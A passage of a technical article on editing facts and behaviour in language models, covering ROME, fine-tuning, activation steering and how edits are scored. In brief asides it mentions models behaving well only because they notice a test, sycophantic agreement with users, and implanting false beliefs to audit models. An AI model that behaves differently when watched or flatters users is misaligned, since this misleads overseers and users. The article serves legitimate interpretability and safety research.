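# Editing facts and behaviour in language models by activation steering, fine-tuning and ROME

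## How a language model recalls a fact, and three ways to change it

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained language model outputs about a chosen fact while leaving the rest of its output unchanged. A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and it has no database of facts that an engineer could correct. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an engineer has to change the calculation that produces "Paris".

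Researchers have three main ways to change a fact that a language model recalls. Fine-tuning trains the model further on text that contains the new fact. Locate-and-edit methods, such as ROME (Rank-One Model Editing, published in 2022), compute a small change to the stored numbers that the model seems to use to recall the old fact. Activation steering alters the model's intermediate results while it runs, without changing the stored numbers. Some of these methods can also change a habit, such as agreeing with whatever the user claims. Following one sentence through a model shows what each method changes.

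### One prompt, layer by layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of similar layers. The model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" through Ministral-3-8B, an open model from Mistral AI. The model splits this prompt into eleven tokens, three for "Eiffel" ("E", "iff" and "el") and one for each of the other eight words.

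The model then looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. From here on the prompt is eleven vectors, one per position, and every layer adds something to each of them. The running total at a position is its residual stream. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

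$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention part and $m$ that of its MLP part. Since layers add and do not overwrite, whatever one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. At each position, it scores the earlier positions for relevance and adds in a weighted mix of their information. Information only flows forwards through the text, so the vector at "Tower" cannot contain anything from "city", which comes later, while the vector at the final "of" can draw on the whole prompt. Each attention layer has several heads that do this separately, each with its own parameters.

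The MLP layer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the incoming vector. One way to read the formula is that $W_{fc}$ compares the incoming vector with many patterns, $\sigma$ lets the strong matches through, and $W_{proj}$ turns those matches into a vector to add to the residual stream. $W_{proj}$ is the matrix that ROME changes.

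After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the last position, the one for "of". It multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model), which gives each token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If "Paris" has the highest probability, the model continues with "Paris". For a long name, the top token may be only the beginning of the answer, such as "Wash" for Washington, and many experiments on facts check only that first token.

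Researchers can apply this last step early, to the vector in a middle layer, to see which token would rank highest if the model stopped there. This method is called the logit lens. He and colleagues used it on the Eiffel Tower prompt and found that the top token at the last position was "city" up to layer 24 and "Paris" from layer 25 on. When "Paris" first ranks highest, the vector already points towards features for France and for major cities. The logit lens shows when the answer becomes readable at the end of the prompt, but the model may well have retrieved it in an earlier layer and at another position.

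### Where "Paris" comes from

The best-known account of the lookup comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 (the version with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, which other papers call GPT-2 XL) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). For each model, they took about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly, then cut individual attention links to see which ones the answer depended on.

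On this account, MLPs in the early layers add a lot of information about the Eiffel Tower to the vector at "Tower", the last token of the subject in our prompt. Meanwhile, attention carries the relation, "is located in the city of", to the final position. In later layers, attention heads at the final position use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the vector at "Tower".

Fairly direct evidence supports this account. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, mainly in lower layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. The logit lens also shows information about the subject accumulating. At the last token of "Iron Man", layer 40 of GPT-2 gives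 high scores to "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark", none of which the prompt mentioned. The account is incomplete, however, since Geva and colleagues found that attention extracted the answer in roughly 70% of predictions.

Meng and colleagues had reached similar conclusions a year earlier by causal tracing, which damages the subject's vectors and then restores one internal state at a time to see which one brings the answer back. They too found that the last subject token mattered most. But they placed the stored facts in the MLPs of the middle layers, whereas Geva and colleagues stress lower MLPs and find that attention heads often store links between subjects and attributes in their own parameters. This disagreement matters in practice because ROME edits a single MLP layer, and its user has to choose which one.

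### Weights and activations

A model's weights are the entries of its matrices, such as $W_{fc}$ and $W_{proj}$, and the few other values that training sets. They stay fixed after training, and the model uses the same weights for every text. Activations are the vectors that the model computes from a particular text, such as the residual stream at "Tower" or the output of the MLP in layer 12. They exist only while the model processes that text.

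A change to a weight applies to every text the model reads afterwards and carries over to any later copy of the model. A change to an activation affects only the current run, so someone has to keep running the code that makes it for the effect to last, and they can undo it by switching that code off.

### A fact as a triple

To compare methods, most researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). The prompt states the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object. An edit is meant to replace this triple with $(s, r, o^*)$, which has the same subject and relation but a new object, such as Rome.

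Making the model output "Rome" after one particular sentence is easier than making its other answers fit the edit. On the project page for their paper, Meng and colleagues describe how an edited GPT-J should behave. When asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower from Berlin, it should give directions to Rome, and it should list Roman sights as the ones nearby. Its answers about where other tourist attractions are should not change. Three scores measure most of this: efficacy (the new object appears on the prompt used for the edit), paraphrase generalisation (it appears under other wordings) and specificity (other facts stay unchanged).

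The triple is a convenient form, but it leaves things out. It has a direction, and Meng and colleagues found that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Many claims that people want to edit are also too big for one triple. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true, with background and consequences. To use a locate-and-edit method on such a claim, they had to split the description into single sentences and rewrite each as a subject with an old and a new object.

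### The three families

**Fine-tuning** changes a model's weights by gradient descent, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts them slightly to make a set of example texts more probable. This happens before anyone uses the edited model. The term covers very different procedures, so a result about fine-tuning is hard to interpret without knowing which texts were used and which weights were trained. The fine-tuning baseline in Meng and colleagues trains one layer on one statement of the new fact. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) instead uses many documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that another language model has written as though the fact were true. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, to implant one claim in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. They trained it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original matrices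 frozen and learns a compact addition to them.

**Locate-and-edit** methods also change weights before use, but they calculate the change for a chosen place in the network instead of training the model on a body of text. ROME takes a single statement of the new fact and alters one matrix in one MLP layer, so that the vector for "Eiffel Tower" retrieves a vector that leads to "Rome". It still needs a short optimisation to find that second vector, using text fragments that the model generates. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) counts the approach among the mainstream ones in knowledge editing, and its successors are still in use. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They used MEMIT, the version of ROME that spreads the change over several layers, because earlier work reports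 that facts are themselves spread over several layers. After the edit, "Rome" became the model's top prediction.

**Activation steering** changes a model's activations while it is answering and leaves its weights unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps: choosing a concept, computing a vector that represents it, and adding that vector to the activations at certain layers during generation. The vector is usually the difference between the model's activations on prompts that show the concept and on prompts that show its opposite. A single pair of prompts can be enough, though sets of a hundred or more are common. Steering is the main method of control in representation engineering, a broader programme that *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) divides into reading concepts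 from a model's activations and controlling the model through them.

*Scalpel and Brush* (2026) notes that a plain steering vector takes little compute and is reversible, but acts all the time. This is a drawback for editing facts, because a vector that pushes the model towards "Rome" would do so for the Louvre as well as the Colosseum. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) address this with a scope detector, which tests each input and switches steering on only when the input concerns the edited fact. They also replace the added vector with a learned transformation of the activations.

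Writing the new fact into the prompt takes less work than any of the three families of methods. It falls outside them because it changes the model's input, but it is a useful baseline. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, a model given a false claim in its prompt readily used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

### Why anyone edits a model

The most common reason given in the literature for editing a model is to keep its facts up to date. Cao and colleagues present editing as a way to correct particular facts without training the model from scratch. Meng and colleagues also want to fix errors, and they add a scientific motive that did a lot to shape ROME. If you can predict where a fact is stored, and a small change there alters that fact and little else, you have learned something about how the network works.

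Developers also want to change how a model behaves. The survey by Bartoszcze and colleagues lists honesty, harmfulness and power-seeking among the concepts that representation engineers try to detect and adjust.

Safety researchers sometimes also want a model to believe something they know to be false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) point out in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that a model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. If researchers could make it believe that it is not in a test, they might see how it would act once deployed. Implanting false beliefs also helps researchers build "model organisms", which are models given a deliberate flaw so that researchers can study it or check whether an auditing method can find it. Another use is to overwrite dangerous technical knowledge with plausible falsehoods.

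It is unclear how well this will work in practice. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to treat any fact placed in a special tag as true. They made preliminary attempts to use the technique in alignment audits, but the results were negative, often because small models already act as if they believe a false situation described in an ordinary prompt.

### Editing a fact and editing a behaviour

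Changing where a model places the Eiffel Tower is a narrow edit. It should apply to one subject and one relation, however the user words the question, and leave everything else unchanged, including the tower's height and the location of Notre-Dame.

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a user writes that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon and asks the model to confirm it. A sycophantic model agrees, even though it answers "Paris" when asked neutrally where the tower is. Editing the model to place the tower in Rome would change its neutral answer but not its tendency to agree with the user. An edit against sycophancy has to make the model correct users on any topic, including those nobody thought of when making the edit, without changing its neutral answers.

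The same property of a method can help with one task and hinder the other. A steering vector that acts on every input is a poor way of changing where the model places one monument, but it may suit changing a habit such as sycophancy. ROME's dependence on a particular subject helps with the monument, but it is hard to say what subject one would give it for sycophancy. Fine-tuning can be used for either task, depending on the training texts.

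The distinction also blurs for the claim that interests safety researchers most, "You are not being tested." One could write this factual claim roughly as a triple, but the researchers who want to implant it care about how the model then behaves on every task it is given.

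## How an edit is scored

Researchers use different rules to calculate efficacy, paraphrase generalisation and specificity. Changing the rule can lower measured efficacy from 98% to 56% on the same model and questions.

### The CounterFact scores

The best-known definitions come from CounterFact, the benchmark that Meng and colleagues released with ROME. Each test compares the probability that the edited model gives to the new object $o^*$ with the probability it gives to the old object $o$. The three scores are the shares of test prompts on which these inequalities hold:

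$$\text{Efficacy:}\quad P(o^* \mid p) > P(o \mid p)$$

$$\text{Paraphrase generalisation:}\quad P(o^* \mid p') > P(o \mid p')$$

$$\text{Specificity:}\quad P(o \mid p_n) > P(o^* \mid p_n)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt used for the edit and $p'$ is a paraphrase of it. The prompt $p_n$ concerns a related subject for which the old object is still the right answer, such as the Louvre if the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location. The inequality is reversed in the last line because the edited model should still give Paris as the Louvre's location.

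An edit passes if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the original, by any margin. Meng and colleagues also report the average margin, which matters for methods that only just succeed. After edits by MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes, GPT-2 XL gave the new object the higher probability on 65.4% of paraphrases, but the average margin was only 12.2 percentage points. For ROME, the figures were 96.4% and 62.7 points.

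To build CounterFact, Meng and colleagues started from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several handwritten sentence templates for each relation. They replaced the object of each fact with another object of the same relation, such as one city with another. They used one template for the edit prompt and two others for the paraphrases. To find nearby subjects, they searched WikiData, a public database of facts, for other things with the same relation and the same original object, then sampled ten prompts about them. They expected damage to appear first in facts about these subjects, because the model represents such subjects in similar ways.

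The benchmark has 21,919 of these records, and their new facts are deliberately false. Earlier benchmarks often tested updates that the model already gave a high probability, which makes editing look easier than it is. As a baseline for edited models, unedited GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one on 22.2% of edit prompts, and the true object a higher probability on only 78.1% of nearby prompts.

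The other common benchmark, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), began as a question-answering dataset. Each record has a question and its answer, a paraphrase of the question, and one unrelated fact to test specificity. Meng and colleagues scored edits on it by checking whether the right answer was the model's top prediction.

The unrelated fact is a weak test of specificity because earlier researchers drew it at random from the whole dataset. A question about a film actor will rarely show that an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location has also changed where the model places the Louvre. On GPT-2 XL, seven editing methods had a specificity on zsRE between 23.2% and 24.9%, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model. MEND scored 24.1%, which suggests that it did almost no damage, but on CounterFact's nearby subjects its specificity fell from 78.1% before the edit to 37.9% after it. Specificity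 on zsRE also has little room to fall, since the unedited model could answer only about a quarter of the unrelated questions.

### Why the overall score is a harmonic mean

An editor can get full marks for efficacy by making the model say "Rome" whenever a prompt asks where something is. To stop two high scores from covering up such a failure, Meng and colleagues combine the three scores with a harmonic mean: three divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. In their GPT-2 XL results, fine-tuning one layer reached 100 for efficacy, 87.9 for paraphrases and 40.4 for specificity, which gives

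$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{87.9}+\frac{1}{40.4}} \approx 65$$

ROME's scores of 100, 96.4 and 75.4 give about 89.

The ordinary average of the fine-tuning scores is 76.1, which is high for a method that got most of the nearby facts wrong. Using the ordinary average can also change which method ranks higher. Constrained fine-tuning, which caps how far any weight may move, scored 99.1, 48.7 and 70.3. Its ordinary average of 72.7 is lower than plain fine-tuning's, but its harmonic mean of 66.9 is slightly higher.

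The most extreme case is a version of MEND trained on CounterFact. It scored 100, 97.0 and 5.5, so it broke nearly every nearby fact. The ordinary average would be 67.5, but the harmonic mean is 14.9, below the unedited model's 30.5.

A harmonic mean doesn't show which of the three scores was low, and it leaves out the quality of the text. Meng and colleagues therefore have the edited model generate free-form text about the subject. They score its fluency, which drops when the text repeats itself, and its consistency, which compares the text's vocabulary with Wikipedia articles about things that really have the new property. In GPT-J, fine-tuning had perfect efficacy, but fluency fell from 622 to 388.

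### Four rules for deciding whether an answer is right

"Efficacy" is also called accuracy, reliability or edit success. None of these names specifies the rule for deciding whether an answer is right, and there are four main rules.

- **Probability comparison** is CounterFact's rule. The new object has to be more probable than the old one, and every other possible answer is irrelevant.
- **Top token** requires the new object to be the model's most probable continuation.
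- **Teacher forcing** supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens. The model predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct ones before it, whatever it would have written itself, and the score is usually the proportion of tokens it gets right.
- **Free generation** lets the model write its own answer. A person, a string match or another language model then marks it.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose an edit is meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rio de Janeiro, and each word of the city's name is one token. After the edit, the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 30%, "Rio" 20% and "Paris" 5% as the next token. Once "Rio" is in the text, the model gives "de" and then "Janeiro" probabilities close to 100%.

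The edit passes the probability comparison because Rio de Janeiro, at just under 20%, is more probable than Paris. It fails both the top-token rule and free generation because "Lyon" ranks first. Under teacher forcing it scores two out of three, because the model misses "Rio" but gets "de" and "Janeiro" right once it is given "Rio". The unedited model would probably score the same, since "de Janeiro" follows "Rio" in almost any text.

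Suppose a stronger edit raises "Rio" to 50%. The edit now passes the first three rules. If the model then writes "Rio de Janeiro, on the banks of the Seine in Paris", a careful marker who reads the whole answer would still fail the edit.

### What happens when the model has to finish its own answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how much the scoring rule matters. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, and used editing to correct a model's wrong answers. They applied six editing methods to Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B (MEND did not run on Llama 3 8B). They made one edit at a time and restored the original model after each.

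One study scored every edit twice. The usual evaluation repeats the edit prompt exactly, supplies the correct preceding tokens as the model answers, cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one and counts matching tokens. The stricter evaluation puts an instruction before the question, lets the model write until it reaches a natural stop, and uses another language model to judge whether the answer is right. Average efficacy on QAEdit was 95.6% under the usual evaluation and 38.9% under the stricter one. Scores also fell on the older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so harder questions in QAEdit can't explain most of the gap.

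Yang and colleagues varied the parts of the evaluation separately, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B, to find out which change mattered most. Their results can be arranged so that each row keeps the changes above it and adds one more. The figures are efficacy in per cent.

| Evaluation | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing evaluation | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
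| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Language model marks the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Answer runs to its natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

WISE and GRACE store new facts in added memory modules and leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE matches the model's activations against a stored list, which makes it the closest of the five methods to activation steering. Adding a few words of instruction before the question lowers GRACE's score by more than half.

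For the other four methods, scores drop most at the last step, where the answer is not cut short. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another answer correctly gave the date of April Fools' Day as April 1st, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Without the instruction, the models were even worse at stopping, and at this step fine-tuning fell from 100% to 20.2% and ROME from 95.4% to 47.8%.

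How much of this counts against the edit depends on its purpose. A developer should count the endless Röntgen answer as a failure, because customers want answers that end. A researcher testing whether a weight change altered the stored fact could reasonably count it as a success. The April Fools' answer is a failure for both, but a test that stops after "April 1st" would not detect the failure.

The rule can also change which method scores higher. On Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning beat ROME on the full QAEdit set under the usual evaluation (100% against 98.7%) but lost to it under the strict one (56.0% against 69.1%). On the other two models, fine-tuning led under both evaluations, but by less than three points under the strict one.

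Paraphrase scores vary just as widely. ROME scored 96.4% on CounterFact paraphrases with GPT-2 XL, using the probability comparison. Yang and colleagues counted matching tokens on Llama 3 8B and got 42.2% for a refined version of ROME on the same benchmark. The models differ as well as the scoring rules, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, and the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the rule.

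### The dispute over specificity

Yang and colleagues focused on whether the new fact takes hold. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (January 2026) makes a similar argument about specificity, also called locality, which is whether facts that should stay the same do so. Most specificity tests compare the edited model's answer with the correct answer in the dataset. The paper argues that this comparison is wrong because the model may not have given that answer even before the edit.

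In its first test, an unedited model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, answered 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions. Another language model judged that only 33% of the answers agreed with the dataset. The other two thirds were already wrong, so an edit could not destroy a correct answer there.

Even where the model agreed with the dataset, it produced the exact expected string only 0.5% of the time, since a strict match counts "MIT" as wrong when the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Teacher forcing was too lenient. The model got 40.6% of tokens right on facts it knew and 37.6% on facts it didn't, so most of the score came from the answers' predictable later words. CounterFact's probability comparison separated the two groups better, but it is an easy test, since the model passed on 97.6% of the facts it knew and 81.2% of those it didn't.

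In the second test, the researchers checked whether the scores respond to damage. MEMIT has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how heavily it penalises changes to what the edited layers output for other facts. The researchers inserted 2,000 facts at once into the same model and varied $\lambda$ from 150 to 1.5 million. A specificity score that works should fall as $\lambda$ decreases, because other facts are then less protected.

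On CounterFact data, the probability comparison fell only from 89.7% at the strongest protection to 87.1% at the weakest. Over the same range, the share of test prompts on which the edited model's top next token matched the unedited model's fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. On zsRE, that share fell from 82.6% to 29.4%, while the teacher-forcing score rose from 39.4% to 42.9%. Both teacher-forcing scores are above the unedited model's 38.5%, so the score is a poor measure of damage because it can improve when an edit disturbs the model.

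The paper's remedy is to drop the dataset's answers and compare the model with itself. For a question $q$ that the edit shouldn't affect, let $f_\theta(q)$ be the unedited model's probabilities for the next token and $f_{\theta^*}(q)$ the edited model's. The first proposed measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(q)\,\|\,f_{\theta^*}(q)\big)$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The second is easier to read. It takes the $k$ most probable tokens before the edit, $S_k(q,\theta)$, and after it, $S_k(q,\theta^*)$, and reports how many they share:

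$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{|S_k(q,\theta)\cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}$$

These measures can distinguish methods that get similar results on the older scores. AlphaEdit, a later locate-and-edit method, scored 87.2% on the probability comparison, and MEMIT scored 87.7%. But AlphaEdit's top-1 overlap was 71.2%, compared with 76.8% for MEMIT, so AlphaEdit had disturbed the model more.

The researchers also ranked ten editing methods on both datasets and measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. $\tau$ was 0.97 when methods were ranked by top-1 overlap, 0.28 by exact matching, and −0.09 by the remaining older scores. The last value compares a ranking by probability comparison on CounterFact with a ranking by teacher forcing on zsRE, so some of the disagreement may come from the different scoring rules.

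The case against zsRE's scores is strong, but the case against CounterFact's comparison is weaker because its scores fell in nearly the right order as protection weakened ($\tau$ of 0.87 on Llama 3, 0.97 on GPT-2 XL and 1.00 on Qwen2.5 7B). On Qwen2.5 they fell by 17 points. The comparison seems more coarse than wrong as a measure of damage.

The test also somewhat favours the remedy. The $\lambda$ penalty discourages any change in the edited layers' output, and the new measures record any change in the model's output, so the two are likely to agree. The paper acknowledges that the strength of the penalty doesn't determine how specific an edit is, and that measuring only the next token misses changes later in an answer.

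A score that leaves out correct answers also can't show whether a fact survived the edit. If the edited model begins "It is in Paris" where it used to begin "Paris", the top token has changed even though the fact is the same. Overlap and divergence measure only how much the output changed, so someone has to read the answer to find out whether the model still puts the Louvre in Paris.

### Harder tests

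CounterFact's specificity prompts change the subject and keep the relation. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAKE*, a paper on editing facts by activation steering, that these prompts therefore can't show whether editing the Eiffel Tower's location has also changed the model's answer about its architect. The prompts also don't test whether the model's other answers reflect the consequences of an edit.

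RippleEdits, a 2023 benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, covers both. Later comparisons mostly use four of its tests and its Popular subset, which contains 885 edits to facts about well-known subjects. Cao and colleagues explain the four tests with an example edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | The new sibling |
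| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | The new sibling's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The new sibling |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Subject aliasing refers to the subject by another name. Both compositionality tests require two facts. In compositionality I, the model must use the edited fact, then recall something about the new object. In compositionality II, the question refers to Prince without naming him, so the model must identify him before applying the edit. This is difficult for any method that depends on recognising the subject's name in the prompt.

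Relation specificity keeps the subject and changes the relation, so it detects edits that also damage the model's other answers about Prince. Which of those answers should stay fixed is debatable. Siblings usually share a mother, so giving Prince a false sibling might reasonably cast doubt on who his mother is. Scialanga and colleagues found some inconsistencies in the dataset, which they think may partly explain why their scores stayed well below 100%.

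Two more tests check whether the edit persists after an objection. Ma and colleagues devised them in 2024, and Scialanga and colleagues reproduce the wording. Both prompts contain the edited fact followed by a challenge to it. In the first, DI, the challenge consists of an objection that this "contradicts my understanding", a claim that the answer must be something else and a request that the model rethink. It does not mention the old object.

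The DII prompt claims that the old fact is true, adds a scripted concession ("Yes! you are right. I apologize for any confusion") and asks the question again. The score for each test is the share of edits after which the model still gives the new object when it picks the most probable token at every step.

A high score on DI or DII means the model keeps the edited fact when a user disputes it, which is what someone correcting an outdated fact would want. But both prompts contain the new object, and Scialanga and colleagues note that DI's repetitive wording often makes models repeat their input. A model could therefore pass by copying, which makes a pass weaker evidence of what Slocum and colleagues call belief depth.

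## How ROME writes one fact into the weights

Meng and colleagues used an experiment they call causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, then developed ROME to write a new fact there. The edit worked, but later experiments showed that the tracing results are a poor guide to which layer to edit.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs one prompt through the model three times. An example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle".

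- In the **clean run**, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
- In the **corrupted run**, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses much of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
- In the **restored run**, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one position and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

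If restoring a single vector brings back "Seattle", that vector must have carried information the answer depends on. Repeating the restored run for every position and layer maps where such vectors are.

Two differences in probability summarise the results. If $P[o]$ is the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}[o]$ in the run that restores the vector $h$, then

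$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and they repeated each run with ten noise samples. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a reported total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

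Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last few layers recovered much of this, which is no surprise, since the model reads its answer from the final vector there. The more interesting result came from the last token of the subject ("le", if the model splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le"). Restoring the vector there at layer 15 of 48 had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. (The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% at the same place, which would make the effect about 6.5 points.)

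To compare the contributions of the MLP and attention layers, Meng and colleagues restored their outputs separately. Restoring one layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. At the end of the prompt, attention had the larger effect.

They also restored the subject's vector in an early layer while keeping the later MLP outputs at that position corrupted. The restored vector then had almost no effect, so information in the early layers has to pass through the middle MLPs before it can affect the output. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead did not cause the same loss of effect.

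These are averages, and individual facts can differ considerably. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", the first in the name, and for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters it is "Mitsubishi". Restoring ten layers at a time also makes the map too coarse to single out one layer.

From these results, Meng and colleagues formed the hypothesis behind ROME. They proposed that each middle MLP layer receives a vector representing the subject and outputs the subject's properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, changing one of these layers should be enough to change a fact.

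### Choosing a key and a value

The matrix $W_{proj}$ in an MLP layer, called $W$ from here on, multiplies an input vector to produce an output vector. Meng and colleagues treat the input as a key $k$ and the output as the value $v$ stored under it. If the columns of $K$ are all the keys in use and the columns of $V$ are their values, then $WK \approx V$. The keys overlap, so changing the value of one can change the values of others. ROME has to find a key for the subject and a value for the new fact, then change $W$ so that it maps the key to the value.

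The key for the Eiffel Tower is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of its name. This vector depends slightly on the words before the name, so ROME averages it over $N$ short texts $x_j$ that all end in the subject $s$:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The model generates the beginnings of these texts itself. In their tests, Meng and colleagues used twenty beginnings, half of them five tokens long and the other half ten. Without them, ROME's overall CounterFact score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

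To find the value, ROME replaces the MLP layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps. The weights stay fixed during this search. The vector that ROME is looking for minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\big\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

where $P_z$ is the model's output with $z$ in place and $P$ its normal output. The sum is small when the model gives the new object a high probability after the edit prompt $p$, again with various beginnings. The divergence is small when $z$ leaves the model's predictions for $p'$, the phrase "{subject} is a", unchanged. For the Eiffel Tower, this means finding a vector that makes the model output "Rome" as the location while it still continues "The Eiffel Tower is a" much as before. The result of the search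 is $v_*$.

### Changing the matrix

The new matrix $W'$ must map $k_*$ to $v_*$ and otherwise disturb the stored pairs as little as possible. ROME therefore minimises $\|W'K - V\|^2$ subject to $W'k_* = v_*$.

This problem has an exact solution. Assume that the old matrix already fits the stored pairs as well as a matrix can. It then satisfies the usual least-squares condition $WKK^T = VK^T$. Adding the constraint introduces an unknown vector $\Lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier), and the condition becomes

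$$W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Write $C$ for $KK^T$. Subtracting the old condition from the new one leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$, and multiplying by the inverse of $C$ gives

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The formula for $\Lambda$ follows from the requirement that $W'k_* = v_*$. Its numerator is the gap between the value the model should retrieve and the value it retrieves now. The change to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name.

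Nobody has a list of the keys that a layer uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 key vectors. They collected these from all kinds of tokens by running Wikipedia articles through the model. They need to do this only once per layer, because $C$ doesn't depend on the fact being edited. An edit to GPT-2 XL then takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

The formula also shows how an edit can leak into other facts. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

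$$W'k - Wk = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1}k}{k_*^T C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

Every key gets some multiple of the same correction. The multiple is 1 for the Eiffel Tower's own key and should be close to 0 for most others. If the Louvre's key resembles the Eiffel Tower's, the Louvre will also get part of the correction towards Rome.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a tiny layer has stored two keys, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and returns each of them unchanged. Then

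$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = KK^T = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

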